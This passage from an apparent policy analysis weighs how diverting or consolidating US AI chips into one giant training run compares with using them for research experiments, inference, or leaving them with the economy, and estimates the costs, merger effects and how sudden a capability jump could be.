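Loss is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.5 on the company's capability index. METR, an independent evaluator, found that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, but that improvement in capabilities has not sped up by as much. Halving reducible loss would probably produce a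 clearly better model, but nobody can say in advance which new tasks it could do.

Better algorithms have recently achieved similar improvements without giant runs. 机器之心 reports that the loss of Anthropic's models fell from 0.250 in April 2026 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2 in November, and to 0.225 for an unreleased model. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in one run, although it would still need a lot of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

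Some algorithmic improvements do little in small runs and much more in large ones, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*. A consolidated run might therefore gain more than the simple exponent implies. But its developers would have no experience at that scale, so they could miss the methods that work best there.

### Other uses for the same chips

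The compute in the middle case for US-controlled chips would pay for 280 runs of 10^26 FLOP. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of how much such experiments are worth:

software progress = research labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If a giant run takes 90% of a developer's research chips for 100 days, then by this formula the developer's software progress slows to 35% of its normal speed. Over the run, the developer loses about 65 days of progress.

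If a government gave 10 million H100e to a developer that already uses 3 million for research, and the developer used them all for experiments, its software progress would almost double. It would gain about 93 extra days of progress over a 100-day period. That is less than the five-month lead from the giant run, but the knowledge from the experiments would improve every later model. The comparison is very rough, since the formula describes steady growth and a developer would struggle to find useful work for four times as many chips overnight.

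A third option is to run more copies of existing models. At 10% utilization, 10 million H100e could generate about 2.2 billion tokens per second with a model of 450 billion active parameters, enough for 44 million copies running around the clock at 50 tokens per second each. Models that need less compute would allow many more copies. Stewart's (2026) upper estimate, in *The Epoch Brief*, is that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist worldwide.

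Running copies of existing models is becoming a better use of chips. According to Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold. A government that wants more code written or more software flaws found this year would probably get more from running copies of today's best model than from training a new one. The case for the giant run is strongest if the government needs something that no number of existing models can do.

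A developer with time to spare could instead train for longer on fewer chips. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, but expects them to stop contributing after about 2027. At some point, a developer is better off waiting to start with newer chips and methods. OpenAI is already close to that point with the reference run. It would need 14 months on its present fleet, but if it started a year from now, it could probably finish in under four months.

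### What the economy would lose

There seems to be no published estimate of the economy-wide cost of diverting AI chips, but market prices allow a rough one. If the government took 10 million of the 30 million US-controlled H100e for 100 days, their rent at $2.74 an hour each would be about $66 billion.

The lost work is worth more than the rent, because most users would have paid more than the market price. It is worth about $80 billion if each 1% rise in price cuts demand by 1%, and about $100 billion if each 1% rise cuts demand by only 0.5%. Either figure is around 1% of America's output over the same period.

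These are low estimates because they assume the least valuable uses stop first. An order that took whole sites would also interrupt valuable work, unless customers could quickly buy computing time elsewhere. Many people also use free AI services, and businesses have built AI into their own products. A sudden loss of service would harm them more than a planned one.

Demand for AI services may also be making it more expensive to divert compute. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. But unsold servers and falling rents in recent weeks suggest that this shortage has eased, at least for now.

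Lost sales could eventually slow the supply of new chips. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of $105 billion in late summer, according to PyTorchKR's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), a Korean summary of an annual industry report. The two companies use this revenue, and the investment it attracts, to pay for more compute. Investors might also hesitate to finance data centers if the government had shown it was willing to take them.

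### Whether a merger would speed up research

Merging the leading laboratories would combine their researchers and methods as well as their chips. In Tadepalli's formula, a laboratory with five times the research compute and the same staff makes progress about twice as fast, and one that also has five times the staff makes progress five times as fast.

The second result is surely too optimistic. The formula assumes that researchers are interchangeable and never duplicate each other's work. In practice, the teams would spend months agreeing on code, methods and management, and some people would leave. Competing laboratories also try different ideas, and a single project might settle on the wrong one.

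Each laboratory probably knows useful methods that the others lack, so a merger could quickly improve the next model by combining them, without any more compute. But this benefit would come only once, and the merged project would no longer have a close rival to push it.

How much pooled compute would help depends partly on what limits research now. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's central finding that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to three times. METR also estimates that Anthropic's AI research has accelerated in the past year, and that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic's growing supply of research chips explains much of the acceleration, which would reduce AI's share to less than half.

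If he is right, pooling chips for experiments could speed up progress considerably. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so the evidence is hard to check.

### How sudden a jump could be

The largest jump would come if developers kept their ordinary runs small and then one of them suddenly used a large part of the country's chips. Going from 10^26 FLOP to the middle case for US-controlled chips would cut reducible loss by about 60%, if the usual scaling exponent holds and the data is good enough. One laboratory could make most of that jump by putting its own chips on one run, without a merger or a government order.

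Outsiders would probably notice a government consolidation months before it produced a model, because cloud customers would lose their machines and companies would go to court. A laboratory that moved its own research chips to a single run would give far fewer signs. For anyone worried about a surprise, how the leading laboratories divide their compute therefore matters at least as much as whether they merge.

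At least one of them is moving in the other direction. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, according to 机器之心.

Better algorithms could also produce a surprise without any consolidation. A run of 10^26 FLOP at 30% utilization and 90% goodput needs only about 21,000 H100e for 100 days, or 0.05% of the world's operating stock. A group with that many chips would still need the leading laboratories' methods, and probably many more chips for experiments. But if those methods leaked or spread, dozens of companies and governments could each train a near-frontier model on chips they already have.
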